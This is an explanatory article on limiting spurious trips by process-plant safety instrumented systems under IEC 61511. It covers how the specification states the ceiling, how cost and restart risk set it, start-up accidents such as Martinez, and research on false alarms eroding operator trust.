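# Maximum spurious trip rate: limiting false shutdowns by safety systems

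## What a spurious trip is and what the specification must say about it

Refineries, chemical works and gas plants hold fluids that can burst a pipe, catch fire or poison people when pressure, temperature or level leaves its normal range. An ordinary control system keeps those quantities near the values operators choose. Most such plants also have a second system that acts only when a measurement crosses a set limit, stopping all or part of the process. Engineers call this second system a safety instrumented system (SIS) and call each protective action it can carry out a safety instrumented function (SIF). The main standard for both is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, to the process industries.

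A spurious trip, also known as a false or nuisance trip, occurs when a safety system stops a plant even though nothing is wrong. The spurious trip rate (STR) is the expected number of these trips per hour or per year. IEC 61511 requires a limit on this rate for every safety instrumented function (SIF). The limit goes into the safety requirements specification (SRS), which states what each SIF must do and how well.

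### A pipeline with three transmitters and two valves

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, draws a pipeline in which a stretch rated to 139 bar feeds a stretch rated to only 48 bar. Three pressure transmitters measure the pressure. A logic solver, in effect a small dedicated computer, reads all three. When at least two of them reach 48 bar, the solver commands two shutdown valves to close. The valves sit one behind the other in the pipe, so either one can stop the flow alone. (Ye puts the trip at the rating itself, which keeps the example simple. A working design would usually trip lower, so that a valve finishes closing before the pressure gets there.)

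Pressure that really reaches 48 bar is a demand, meaning a process condition that requires the SIF to act. The safe state is the process condition in which the hazard cannot develop, which here means no flow into the weaker stretch of pipeline. Pipelines are an easy case, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), an unchanged reprint of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, notes that some processes must pass through several intermediate states before the final one, and that others stay safe only under continuous control.

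The rule that two transmitters must agree is an example of voting. Engineers write voting rules as MooN ("M out of N"), where N is the number of parallel channels and M is the number needed to make the function act. The transmitters are 2oo3, the valves 1oo2, and the single logic solver 1oo1.

### Silence on demand, and action without one

According to *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a safety system can fail in two ways. It can fail to perform when a demand comes, or it can perform when there is none.

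The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) measures how likely a rarely needed safety function is to fail when it is needed. IEC 61511 sorts PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level divides both ends by ten, so SIL 4 ends at 0.00001. If the pipeline has a real overpressure once in ten years and the function has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, the function will fail to stop an overpressure about once in 2,000 years. When demands come more than about once a year, the standard normally uses the frequency of dangerous failures instead.

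A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if its actuator seizes, nobody knows until a demand comes or a technician tries to close the valve. The technician's attempt is a proof test, which is meant to reveal faults that nothing else has revealed. The longer the interval between proof tests, the longer a hidden fault can last and the higher the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

The failures behind spurious trips, by contrast, rarely stay hidden. The current text of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), reserves "overt" for failures that are apparent as they occur and "detected" for those that stay hidden until a test or inspection finds them. A valve that slams shut is an overt failure. Ye treats nearly all the failures behind spurious trips as revealed by diagnostics, routine inspection or the trip itself. A plant can therefore count its spurious trips from its own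 logs, while for most functions the PFD remains a calculated number that few real demands ever test.

The pipeline's layout protects better against a failure to shut down than against a spurious trip. With 2oo3 voting, the function still trips if one transmitter sticks low and does not trip if one jumps high. The two valves protect only against a failure to shut down. If one sticks open, the other still stops the flow, but if either closes by itself, the flow stops. Ye therefore insists on two separate reliability diagrams for the valves, one with them in parallel for stopping the flow, since one is enough, and one with them in series for staying open, since both must do so.

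### One element, one function, one process

Engineers use "spurious trip" loosely, for anything from a glitch in one instrument to a shutdown of the whole plant. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events that this usage conflates.

A *spurious operation* is the activation of a single element of the SIS when no specified process demand is present. For example, one transmitter drifts and reads 50 bar while the pipeline is at 35 bar. The other two transmitters read correctly, so the vote to trip fails and the flow continues.

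A *spurious trip* is the activation of one or more elements that makes the whole function act with no demand. For example, one of three transmitters may drift and read high, and a second may also read high before anyone repairs the first. Two of the three then agree, so the logic solver closes the valves. A single valve closing on its own also causes a spurious trip under 1oo2 voting, because the function needs only one valve to close.

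A *spurious shutdown* is a partial or full stop of the process with no demand. The flow stops, and so do the units that depend on it. If a second line can carry the flow, the trip may not cause a shutdown. A failed pump, an operator's mistake or a spurious trip of another SIF can also cause a spurious shutdown.

Other documents define spurious trips differently, and Lundteigen and Rausand's slides collect several definitions. ISA-TR84.00.02, a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines a spurious trip as an unintended process shutdown. The PDS method, a Norwegian handbook approach to calculating reliability, applies the term to a single element as well as to a function. ISO/TR 12489, a reliability report for the petroleum industry, has four terms of its own, including "critical safe failure" and "spurious safety action".

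The specification must say whether its maximum rate counts spurious operations of individual elements or spurious trips of the whole function. Suppose each of three transmitters falsely reads high once in twenty years. Together they produce 0.15 spurious operations a year, but almost none of these causes a trip, because the vote needs two at the same time. The transmitters therefore exceed a limit of 0.1 per year if the engineer counts element operations, but easily meet it if the engineer counts trips of the function.

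"Without a demand" also needs some care. A flame detector may respond to reflected sunlight when there is no fire, or to a welder's torch, whose flame is real but is not the fire that the function exists to fight. Lundteigen and Rausand call both of these false demands and add them to the spurious trip rate. Similarly, if a technician on the pipeline applies test pressure to two transmitters at once, both read correctly and the valves close, even though there was no need to shut down the pipeline.

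### What clause 10.3.2 requires

Clause 10.3.2 of the current edition of IEC 61511-1 lists what the SRS must contain, including, as Ye quotes it, the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF". The 2003 edition had the same item in clause 10.3.1, fifteenth of twenty-seven, but without the words "for each SIF". With those words, each function needs its own limit, and limits on individual transmitters or a single figure for the whole plant do not meet the requirement. The list has also grown. Kenexis, a consultancy whose podcast goes through the standard clause by clause, counts 29 bullets in 10.3.2. The text has been stable for some time, and the pack of the whole series that IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

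The standard does not set a maximum spurious trip rate. For the PFD it has a table of bands, one for each SIL, and engineers use a hazard analysis to determine which band a function needs. None of the six tables in Part 1 gives similar bands for spurious trips, and the standard does not explain how to work out whether a design complies. Lundteigen and Rausand read it as requiring engineers to estimate the rate and consider it when they choose a design, but letting them decide how.

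The standard does give some guidance on form. According to a note in the 2003 edition, requirements should be clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible. "The function shall avoid unnecessary trips" is not precise. A usable entry gives a number of trips per unit of time and defines what counts as a spurious trip.

An extract from an SRS for the pipeline might read as follows. The layout and the 48 bar figure come from Ye, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

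| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Stop the flow into the 48-bar pipework on high pressure |
| Safe state | No flow; at least one shutdown valve closed |
| Source and rate of demand | Failure of the pressure control loop, about once in 10 years |
| Trip point | 48 bar rising, on two of three transmitters |
| Response time | Flow stopped within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching the trip point |
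| SIL and mode | SIL 2, demand mode |
| Proof-test interval | 12 months |
| Response to a detected transmitter fault | Alarm; repair within 72 hours, otherwise shut down |
| Maximum spurious trip rate | 0.1 per year for the whole function, counting every closure of either valve without a demand |
| Reset | Manual, after the operator has confirmed the cause |

Reliability data are usually given in failures per million hours, and 0.1 spurious trips per year is about 11 per million hours. This is an expected rate, so a system that meets it may still trip spuriously within ten years. If spurious trips arrive at random at exactly this rate, as is usually assumed, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 63 percent.

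The neighbouring entries affect how hard the ceiling is to meet. A trip point close to the normal operating pressure means a transmitter can drift less before it calls for a trip. A short response time gives the logic solver less time to check whether a high reading lasts. The response to detected faults has the most direct effect. The 2003 edition lets the owner of a redundant subsystem choose between going to the safe state at once and continuing to run while technicians repair the fault within a set time. The sample uses the second option. Under the first, every transmitter fault that the diagnostics caught would close the valves. Ye would count those closures in the spurious trip rate, as would Lundteigen and Rausand.

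The sample's ceiling of one spurious trip in ten years equals its expected rate of real demands. If a function ran at that ceiling, about half its trips would be spurious, yet it would still fully meet its specification.

### "Safe" in one document, "critical" in another

IEC 61508 classifies spurious trips as safe failures, which it defines as failures that either make the safety function operate spuriously, putting the equipment into a safe state or keeping it there, or make such an operation more likely. OREDA, an equipment reliability database that oil and gas companies built from their own records, classifies spurious trips as critical failures because they interrupt production. The classifications differ because they are based on different kinds of loss.

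The IEC label follows from a deliberate design choice. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that designers usually want a shutdown when the process is upset, so they also make the equipment shut down on certain component failures and on loss of power. For example, a valve that needs power to stay open will close when a cable breaks. That is the right way to fail when the hazard is overpressure, but it also makes the system prone to spurious activation.

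But "safe" has a narrow meaning here. The current edition of IEC 61511-1 notes that a failure is dangerous "only with regard to a given SIF", and the same must hold for a safe one. Lundteigen and Rausand give two cases in which the supposedly safe action creates a hazard: an airbag that inflates while the car is moving, and an outlet valve that closes without cause on a production separator, the vessel that splits a well's output into oil, gas and water. The well keeps feeding the separator after the valve closes. The limitation is plainer in the 2003 edition, which defines a failure as safe if it cannot put the *safety system* into a hazardous or non-working state and does not mention the rest of the plant.

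The label can also make bad equipment look good. Both standards define a safe failure fraction, the share of a device's random hardware failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. *Effect of Safe Failures on the Reliability of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2008), a master's thesis, explains that this fraction helps to decide how many additional channels a function needs. A programmable logic solver with 100 undetected dangerous failures, 100 detected dangerous failures and 200 safe failures per billion hours has a safe failure fraction of 300/400, or 75 percent. At SIL 2, a table in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 required enough redundancy for such a device to survive one fault. With 900 safe failures instead of 200, the fraction would be 1,000/1,100, or 91 percent, and the table would have required no redundancy, although the device would be just as dangerous and have four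 and a half times as many safe failures. The 2016 edition replaced that table with one based on the SIL.

OREDA's term "critical" has the opposite weakness, because it covers a shutdown valve that closes too early as well as one that fails to close on command, leaks when closed or closes too slowly. An engineer who used the total critical failure rate in a PFD calculation would count premature closures as dangerous and make the valve look worse than it is. To calculate either the PFD or the spurious trip rate, the engineer has to separate the data by failure mode.

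According to Lundteigen and Rausand, ISO/TR 12489 discusses spurious activation at length and calls for a balance between safety and production, with an analysis to confirm that the design achieves it. This approach is closest to the purpose of an SRS that specifies both a SIL and a maximum spurious trip rate.

The IEC definition remains in force for now. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 as the published version and gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

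### Why engineers pass over the entry

Ye, a consultant in functional safety, reports that safety engineers often ignore the requirement and that many do not know the concept. This is a practitioner's testimony and does not rest on a survey, but Ye gives specific reasons. Engineers associate spurious trips only with safe failures, which do not seem like a safety engineer's problem. They focus on the PFD, or on the failure frequency for functions in constant use, because those figures determine the SIL. Those who do want to calculate a spurious trip rate find little literature, and no formula in either IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

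The first reason is wrong even on safety grounds. Besides lost production, Ye justifies the ceiling by citing errors during restart and operators who stop trusting a function and bypass it.

The complaint about literature needs some qualification, because Lundteigen and Rausand had published a set of formulas twelve years earlier, and Ye draws on a textbook by Rausand and on the PDS handbook. This material was outside the two standards that engineers must follow, and it was uneven. Ye finds an error in the ISA report's formula for 2oo4 voting. Lundteigen and Rausand's slides compare three published methods, each of which gives a different expression for a plain 1oo2 pair. An engineer who wanted to check the pipeline's valves against their maximum spurious trip rate had to choose a method without guidance from IEC 61511.

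## Choosing the ceiling: lost production and the dangers of restarting

Under IEC 61511, a safety system's specification must include a maximum spurious trip rate, which the plant's owner chooses. The owner can calculate one limit from the cost of a trip and another from the danger of restarting the plant. The specification should use the lower of the two.

### The price of one trip

Most of the cost is usually lost production, counted from when the valves close until saleable product flows again. The right measure is the margin on that output, since the plant still has the feed it did not process. A stop of a few hours may lose nothing if the unit has a well-filled tank downstream, but stopping a unit that feeds four others may stop all of them. Material made while the unit runs down and warms up is often off specification, so the plant has to process it again or sell it cheaply. The plant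 also flares gas that it has nowhere to send. Spurious activation can also put stress on components and systems, according to Lundteigen and Rausand.

Published prices are rough. Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018), a note from an engineering firm, puts the cost of an unnecessary shutdown at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL*, from a functional safety consultancy, has an example scale that runs from under €100,000 to €50 million per trip. Neither rests on a survey, and a range that wide is reason enough for a plant to do its own sum. For a mid-sized unit it might look like this, with every figure invented:

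| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost margin | 20 hours at $15,000 an hour | $300,000 |
| Off-specification product | 400 tonnes reprocessed at $150 a tonne | $60,000 |
| Flaring | Lost gas and emission charges | $20,000 |
| Equipment | Inspection, seals and gaskets | $20,000 |
| One trip | | $400,000 |

If the owner will accept losing $200,000 a year to false trips of this unit, and each trip loses $400,000, the ceiling is 0.5 trips a year. A SIF gets that whole allowance only if nothing else can trip the unit. If twenty functions can trip it and share the allowance equally, each gets 0.025 trips a year, or one in 40 years.

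The weak point is the budget, which is arbitrary until someone compares it with the cost of reducing trips further. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a tool in the company's software, compares the cost of lost production hours with the extra investment in a design such as 2oo3, which one faulty component cannot trip. At $400,000 a trip, hardware that cuts the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 a year saves $36,000 a year, so it is worth having if buying, testing and maintaining it costs less than that. An owner who keeps adding hardware until the next item would cost more than it saves has a defensible rate to write into the specification, with some margin.

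The Malaysian oil company Petronas seems to reason this way. According to Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas*, a study of one new plant found that 1oo2 transmitters gave poor availability and that 2oo3 did better. The plant still used 1oo2 where that arrangement met the safety requirements. Petronas repeats such studies every five years, which makes sense for a ceiling based on money because profit margins change.

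### Limits that companies write down

Few companies publish their ceilings. The best account of practice comes from Kenexis, whose president, Ed Marszal, has contributed to the ISA's committee on safety instrumented systems since 1994. Marszal considers a blanket limit of one spurious trip in five or ten years reasonable, which is 0.2 or 0.1 a year. For a batch plant that can restart in five minutes, he recommends writing "infinity" as the limit, provided that a trip creates no hazard. The entry shows that someone considered the rate and decided it did not matter.

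Setting the same limit for every function can be misleading because trips add up. Twenty functions that each trip falsely once in ten years will stop a plant twice a year on average, even if each meets its specification. Marszal objects to the standard's wording for a similar reason. Several functions often share one valve, and the important figure is how often that valve moves. To get the figure per SIF that the standard requires, an owner can first set a limit for the plant or the valve, then divide it among the functions that can cause the trip.

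Risknowlogy proposes spurious trip levels to complement the safety integrity levels. In its example, a trip costing €100,000 to €500,000 calls for level 1, at which the probability of a spurious trip is between 0.01 and 0.1. Each further level cuts the probability tenfold, and level 6 covers trips costing €20 million to €50 million. The costs rise more slowly than the probabilities fall, so the expected loss drops from €50,000 at the top of level 1 (€500,000 times 0.1) to €50 at the top of level 6 (€50 million times one in a million). A company that a single large loss could ruin might want such steep reductions, and Risknowlogy does tell each company to calibrate the levels to its own finances and insurance. Most owners, however, would be spending heavily to prevent very little expected loss. The levels also give a probability without a time period, so an engineer would still have to convert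 them into trips per year.

### What makes a restart dangerous

A spurious trip stops a healthy plant, perhaps leaving it half empty and cooling, and people then have to restart it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body in the United States, explains the danger to plant workers in its one-page bulletin *Startup Hazards* (2005). Many plants need manual operation during start-up. Feed tanks may be empty and hand valves in the wrong position. Managers want production back, and operators may have worked long hours during the shutdown. A continuous plant may start up so rarely that nobody on shift has much experience of it.

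The safety system itself adds manual steps to a restart. Plants generally do not let it restart equipment automatically when a reading returns to normal, because that could create a new hazard. Marszal describes a safety function that moves two valves as its main action and ten more as secondary actions. Operators reset all twelve one at a time, in the order the procedure gives. Some valves have a latch that someone must go out and lift by hand, which puts that person next to the equipment at a dangerous time.

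An emergency trip can also leave the plant in a different condition from a planned stop. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), a conference paper based on a CCPS guideline, raises the questions of whether the shutdown damaged anything, whether the equipment came to rest in an unusual safe state, and whether it therefore needs its own start-up procedure. The guideline, CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, treats start-up after unscheduled and emergency shutdowns separately from start-up after a normal one. If a plant has only one written start-up procedure, the first step may not match the plant's condition after a trip.

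A start-up also suspends some protections. Kenexis calls restarting a pump after a low-flow trip a practical puzzle. A stopped pump delivers no flow, so a function that trips on low flow will keep it stopped until an operator or a timer temporarily bypasses the function. During that time, the pump runs without low-flow protection.

Some overrides have no such excuse. In 2008 a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, during a restart after a long outage, killing two workers. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, investigators found that staff had intentionally overridden an interlock meant to keep chemical residue out of the vessel until it held clean solvent at a safe temperature. *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, lists the disabling of safety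 interlocks and the presence of workers who didn't need to be there among the issues in another start-up fire.

### The heater at Martinez

Just after midnight on November 19, 2023, a heater tube burst at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, about an hour after operators had relit the heater following an automatic trip. CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) describes the night's events almost minute by minute.

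The heater warmed a mixture of diesel and hydrogen as it flowed through metal tubes. The flow also kept the tubes from overheating, so a SIF would cut off the fuel if the flow fell too low. During warm-up, operators sent hydrogen through a separate start-up pipe with two hand valves, A and B. Only A should have been open, but at some point both were. When operators switched to diesel on November 11, they closed A and left B open, and part of the flow bypassed the heater by running backwards through B. The flow meters were upstream of the branch, so they didn't detect the loss.

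The tubes did get hot, and operators asked for an infrared scan to check the readings. The supervisor who volunteered misunderstood the request and scanned the outside of the heater. The outside was 300 to 400 °F cooler than the readings from the upper tubes, so the control room operator thought those readings were too high. Several hours later, a fire elsewhere in the unit forced a shutdown. At a shift meeting that evening, technical staff heard the scan results, found no cause for the high readings in the process data and concluded that the sensors might have failed. After repairs, the crew resumed the start-up about four days after the shutdown. They did not formally check every valve, and Valve B was still open.

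At about 10:25 p.m. on November 18, operators switched to diesel again, and this time most of it bypassed the heater. They began lighting more burners to reach the target temperature. At about 10:45, the safety system detected a loss of flame on one burner and shut the heater down. The crew waited for a timed purge to clear the heater of gas and restarted it at about 11:15 with a different set of burners. The day before, workers had fitted cover plates over the air inlets of six idle burners to reduce emissions. Two of the four burners now lit still had their plates on. The operators could not see the plates from where they stood, and the procedure did not include removing them. Without enough air, some of the fuel probably rose unburnt and ignited among the upper tubes.

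High-temperature alarms began at about 11:30. Control room staff responded by sending more diesel, which also bypassed the heater. By 12:20 two readings had passed 1,700 °F (about 930 °C), against a design limit of 1,120 °F. None of the alarms required a shutdown, although the staff could have ordered one remotely. Instead they asked a field operator to turn off individual burners by hand. One minute later the tube burst beside the field operator, who suffered third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of the body. The damage came to about $350 million, and the unit stayed shut for a year.

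Another interlock, meant to shut the heater down when the start-up pipe's own meter read zero, might have prevented this. That meter could not register reverse flow, so it read zero, but somebody had disabled the interlock, probably because nobody expected hydrogen in that pipe.

This accident shows how a restart can go wrong, but it is not clear evidence of harm from a spurious trip. CSB reports a loss of flame and does not call the signal false. Valve B was open well before the flame trip, and the crew was already lighting more burners when the trip came, so it might have lit a covered one anyway. The unit was also starting up for the first time since its conversion from petroleum. The trip still made the crew relight the heater in the middle of the night, with a fault already in the piping, and a trip on a false flame signal would have done the same.

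### What the accident statistics measure

Three figures recur in arguments about restarts, and two of them appear in a CSB safety digest. One, which the digest attributes to CCPS, is that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. The footnote cites a 1995 CCPS book, which cites a 1992 collection of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The figure is therefore more than thirty years old and comes from expensive accidents.

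The fivefold figure is also ambiguous. If it compares numbers of incidents, five out of every six happen during start-up. If it compares incidents per hour, and a plant spends 2 percent of its time starting up, start-ups account for only about 9 percent of incidents. The digest appears to mean numbers of incidents, since it adds that a majority happen during start-up. That is hard to reconcile with CCPS's own bulletin, which reports that three of the 38 major incidents CSB had investigated since 1998, or 8 percent, occurred during start-up of continuous process equipment. However, those three killed 22 people, and more start-up accidents happened in batch processes.

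The digest's other figure, attributed to "a 2010 study", is that 50 percent of incidents in refining occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The study is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, on a method for reviewing procedures. The article takes the figure from a 1998 analysis of past incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries. Its version is more useful than the digest's because it also gives the time plants spend in these transient operations, which is less than 10 percent. Since at least half of incidents happen in that time, plants have at least nine times as many incidents per hour in transient operation as in steady running.

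But Ostrowski and Keim use "transient" broadly, to include running with a major pump out of service, changes of feedstock, runaway reactions and even a loss of containment. A plant that has just sprung a leak is by definition in abnormal operation, so some accidents may be counted as transient only because of the accident itself. Restarts could therefore account for much less than half.

The third figure comes from insurance. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reviews 140 man-made losses of more than $50 million each at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2021. Its percentages come from an earlier analysis, from 2016, in which failures of operations were the main cause of 57 percent of losses, and 63 percent of those losses happened during transient operation. Multiplying the two shows that operations failures during transient operation caused about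 36 percent of all the losses. Start-up was by far the most common initiator among the transient cases. The threshold leaves out accidents that killed people but destroyed little property, and the analysis does not include the hours plants spent in each state, so it cannot be used to calculate a loss rate for each one.

None of these sources separates restarts after spurious trips from other start-ups. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, groups different kinds of events as start-up accidents. The fires at the Wood River refinery and at Kuraray followed planned maintenance outages. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, where a toxic release killed four employees, the process had shut down five days earlier for a reason the alert does not give. The explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, happened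 as staff switched from one heat exchanger to another, without a plant restart.

Restarting after a spurious trip may be safer than the average start-up, because a planned outage often leaves behind new equipment and open pipework, and a spurious trip usually does not. But it may also be more dangerous, because nobody has prepared for it. The statistics do not show which is true. They also do not give the chance of a serious accident per restart, which is the number most needed to set a ceiling.

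### A ceiling from restart risk

The chance that a restart causes an accident can only be estimated, and the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a function faces 0.1 real demands a year and has a PFD of 0.001. It will fail to stop a real hazard 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years, which is the residual risk. Now suppose that one restart in 1,000 causes an equally severe accident. If the function trips spuriously 0.5 times a year, which the loss budget above would have allowed, restarts add 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 accidents a year. Spurious trips would then cause five times as many accidents as the function's failures on demand.

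An owner who wants the risk from these restarts to stay no higher than the residual risk needs:

ceiling = demand rate × PFD ÷ chance of an accident per restart

Here that gives 0.1 × 0.001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.1 spurious trips a year. If a restart accident would do only a tenth of the harm, the ceiling rises to 1 a year.

The rule has an odd consequence, though. A better function has a lower residual risk, and so gets a stricter ceiling, while a poor one may trip as often as it likes so long as it stays dangerous in the other way too. The rule also ignores the restarts that follow real demands, which are just as risky. A sounder method fixes a total and makes everything fit inside it. In the example, the function's failures contribute 0.0001 accidents a year, restarts after real demands another 0.0001, and restarts after spurious trips, at the ceiling of 0.1, a further 0.0001. Take their sum, 0.0003,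 as the tolerable total, and change one input at a time:

| Changed input | Ceiling if restart risk may equal residual risk | Ceiling if total risk may reach 0.0003 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| One restart in 10,000 causes an accident | 1 a year | 1.9 a year |
| One restart in 500 causes an accident | 0.05 a year | None allowed |
| PFD of 0.0001 | 0.01 a year | 0.19 a year |
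| PFD of 0.002 | 0.2 a year | None allowed |
| Real demand once in 100 years | 0.01 a year | 0.28 a year |

Where the columns change in opposite directions, the right-hand one makes more sense, because a safer function can be allowed more false trips. "None allowed" means the owner must improve the function or the restart procedure, since no design has a spurious trip rate of zero.

The chance of an accident per restart dominates both columns, yet it has the least evidence of any input. CSB's Martinez investigation allows a very rough check. CSB counts at least eight ruptures of heater tubes reported from 2020 through 2024, seven of them during start-up, abnormal operation or emergency shutdown. It also cites an estimate of about 3,000 fired heaters in American refineries. If each heater starts up once a year, seven accidents in five years would be about one per 2,000 start-ups. The true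 figure for heaters is probably lower, because some of the seven accidents did not occur during start-up and some may have happened outside refineries. But a whole unit can fail in more ways than its heater alone, so one in 1,000 is plausible for a hazardous unit, though only as an order of magnitude.

The danger of each restart may also depend on how many restarts there are. Ostrowski and Keim point out that more reliable plants leave operators less familiar with unusual tasks. If halving the spurious trips doubled the danger of each remaining restart, the total danger from restarts would stay the same. This does not justify keeping spurious trips for practice. Clarke recommends testing operators every year on emergency procedures, including hot restarts, preferably on a simulator, and drilling each operator in every main scenario at least once every three years. A plant that cannot do this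 should assume a higher danger per restart in the calculation.

### When the trip itself does the harm

For some functions, such as airbags, a false activation can be dangerous even without a restart. The same formula works if the last term becomes the chance that a false activation causes an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car has a serious crash once in 200 years and its airbag fails to inflate in one crash out of 1,000. The residual risk is 0.000005 a year. If one false deployment in 20 causes an equally bad crash, the ceiling is 0.000005 ÷ 0.05, or one false deployment per 10,000 car-years. A fleet of a million cars could still have 100 false deployments a year at that rate.

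Marszal's example from the process industries is a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that breaks heavy oil into lighter products at high pressure. If the reaction runs away, a valve opens and releases the pressure to the flare. A false trip sends a huge amount of flammable material to the flare, possibly more than it can handle, and liquid carried along may damage the flare system. Rapid depressuring can also strip the protective lining from the reactor wall. The metal behind it may then corrode until the vessel leaks, long after the false trip.

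Designers therefore often break the usual rule that a loss of power or air should cause a trip. On many hydrocrackers, a spring holds the depressuring valve shut and air pressure has to open it, so a failed air supply does not depressurize the reactor. But the valve then also can't open if the reaction runs away while the air supply is down. The standard permits this arrangement with additional measures, such as alarms on the loss of air or power. Several functions can open the same valve, so designers need to add up the functions' ceilings to judge how often it could open falsely.

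Other systems can hardly ever be stopped safely. A set of exercises from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) gives fly-by-wire aircraft as an example. Many modern aircraft are almost impossible to fly without their automatic systems, so those systems have to keep operating after a fault. A function that switched off the flight controls as a precaution would cause an accident. The ceiling on false shutdowns for such a system therefore has to be about as strict as any other safety target.

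### Whether a ceiling puts production first

A reader could suspect, with some reason, that the ceiling is a commercial demand presented as a safety requirement. Risknowlogy itself says the standards omit spurious trip levels because such levels primarily represent economic loss. The cheapest ways to reduce false trips can also weaken protection: moving the trip point further from normal operation, lengthening the delay before the function acts, or requiring two sensors to agree where one was enough.

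The specification guards against this by stating the SIL, the trip point and the response time as separate requirements. A design that misses one of them to meet the ceiling is unacceptable, even if it saves money. The ceiling should therefore restrict the choice only among designs that are already safe enough, as it did at Petronas. If no design can meet both the safety requirements and the ceiling at an acceptable cost, the owner should relax the ceiling if it was set only to limit financial losses. The owner can't do this if the ceiling was set to limit restart risk, because more spurious trips would mean more restart accidents.

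The strength of the safety argument depends on the plant. If only one restart in 100,000 led to a serious accident, the first calculation above would allow ten spurious trips a year. Any stricter limit would have to be justified by cost, or by the effect of false trips on operators, who may start to bypass a function they distrust. An owner in that position should give the actual reason for the limit in the specification, because calling a production target a safety requirement makes it harder to relax later when it conflicts with a real safety requirement.

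A ceiling could do direct harm if managers count precautionary shutdowns against a plant's allowance of false trips, because operators will then hesitate to order them. At Martinez, one more shutdown was needed to prevent the accident, and the control room had the means to order it. Clarke asks for a culture that does not penalise operators for stopping a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for comfort. The ceiling should count only shutdowns that the safety function triggers without a demand, and exclude those that operators order themselves.

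## How spurious trips lead operators to bypass protection

A safety function that keeps stopping a healthy plant gives operators a reason to disable it. Suppose cold weather makes two of the pipeline's three pressure transmitters read high, and the valves close on a normal flow three times in one winter. The crew comes to believe that a high-pressure trip means bad transmitters. On the next cold night the supervisor switches on a bypass, which disables the function while the pipeline keeps running, so a technician can check the transmitters in the morning. By then the weather has warmed and the technician finds nothing wrong. The bypass stays on in case the trouble returns, later crews don't know about it, and the pipeline runs all summer without overpressure protection.

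Ye gives operators' distrust of safety systems that trip falsely as one reason to limit spurious trips. Experiments mostly support the claim that false alarms reduce trust. The evidence that lost trust leads operators to bypass protection is weaker, mainly testimony and scattered cases, and in several well-documented bypass accidents the operators had other motives. It is easy to find examples of temporary bypasses that were left in place.

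### The "cry wolf" effect

Psychologists use alarms to study lost trust because a person decides how to respond to an alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the loss of trust to low alarm thresholds. Designers set them low so that the system misses as little as possible, but most of the resulting alarms are false. Users then trust the system less and respond slowly or not at all.

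The alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is what matters to the user. Even an accurate detector has a low predictive value when real danger is rare. The same arithmetic applies to trips. If a function faces one real demand every ten years and trips falsely once every two years, 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent, of its trips are real.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90 percent of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest answered all the alarms or none. Matching is a poor strategy if a missed danger and a wasted response are equally harmful. When 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 percent of the time, but one who answers three in four at random is right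 only 62.5 percent of the time.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 people. Participants used an alarm to help with a quality control task while also doing other work, and 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm, and most students left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were true. In the second, participants could check each alarm against raw data, which took time from their other work, and the effect was much smaller. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but adding another task did.

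Operators' ability to check alarms may explain why some field data show no effect of false alarms on their responses. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Across five control centres, 47 percent of the alerts were false, but centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. It may also matter that just over half the alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people still responded quickly when 39 percent of alarms were true, and slowed down only at 25 percent. The share of true alerts can be much lower in practice. *The impacts of systematic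 false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 alerts in 11 months at one West African centre were false.
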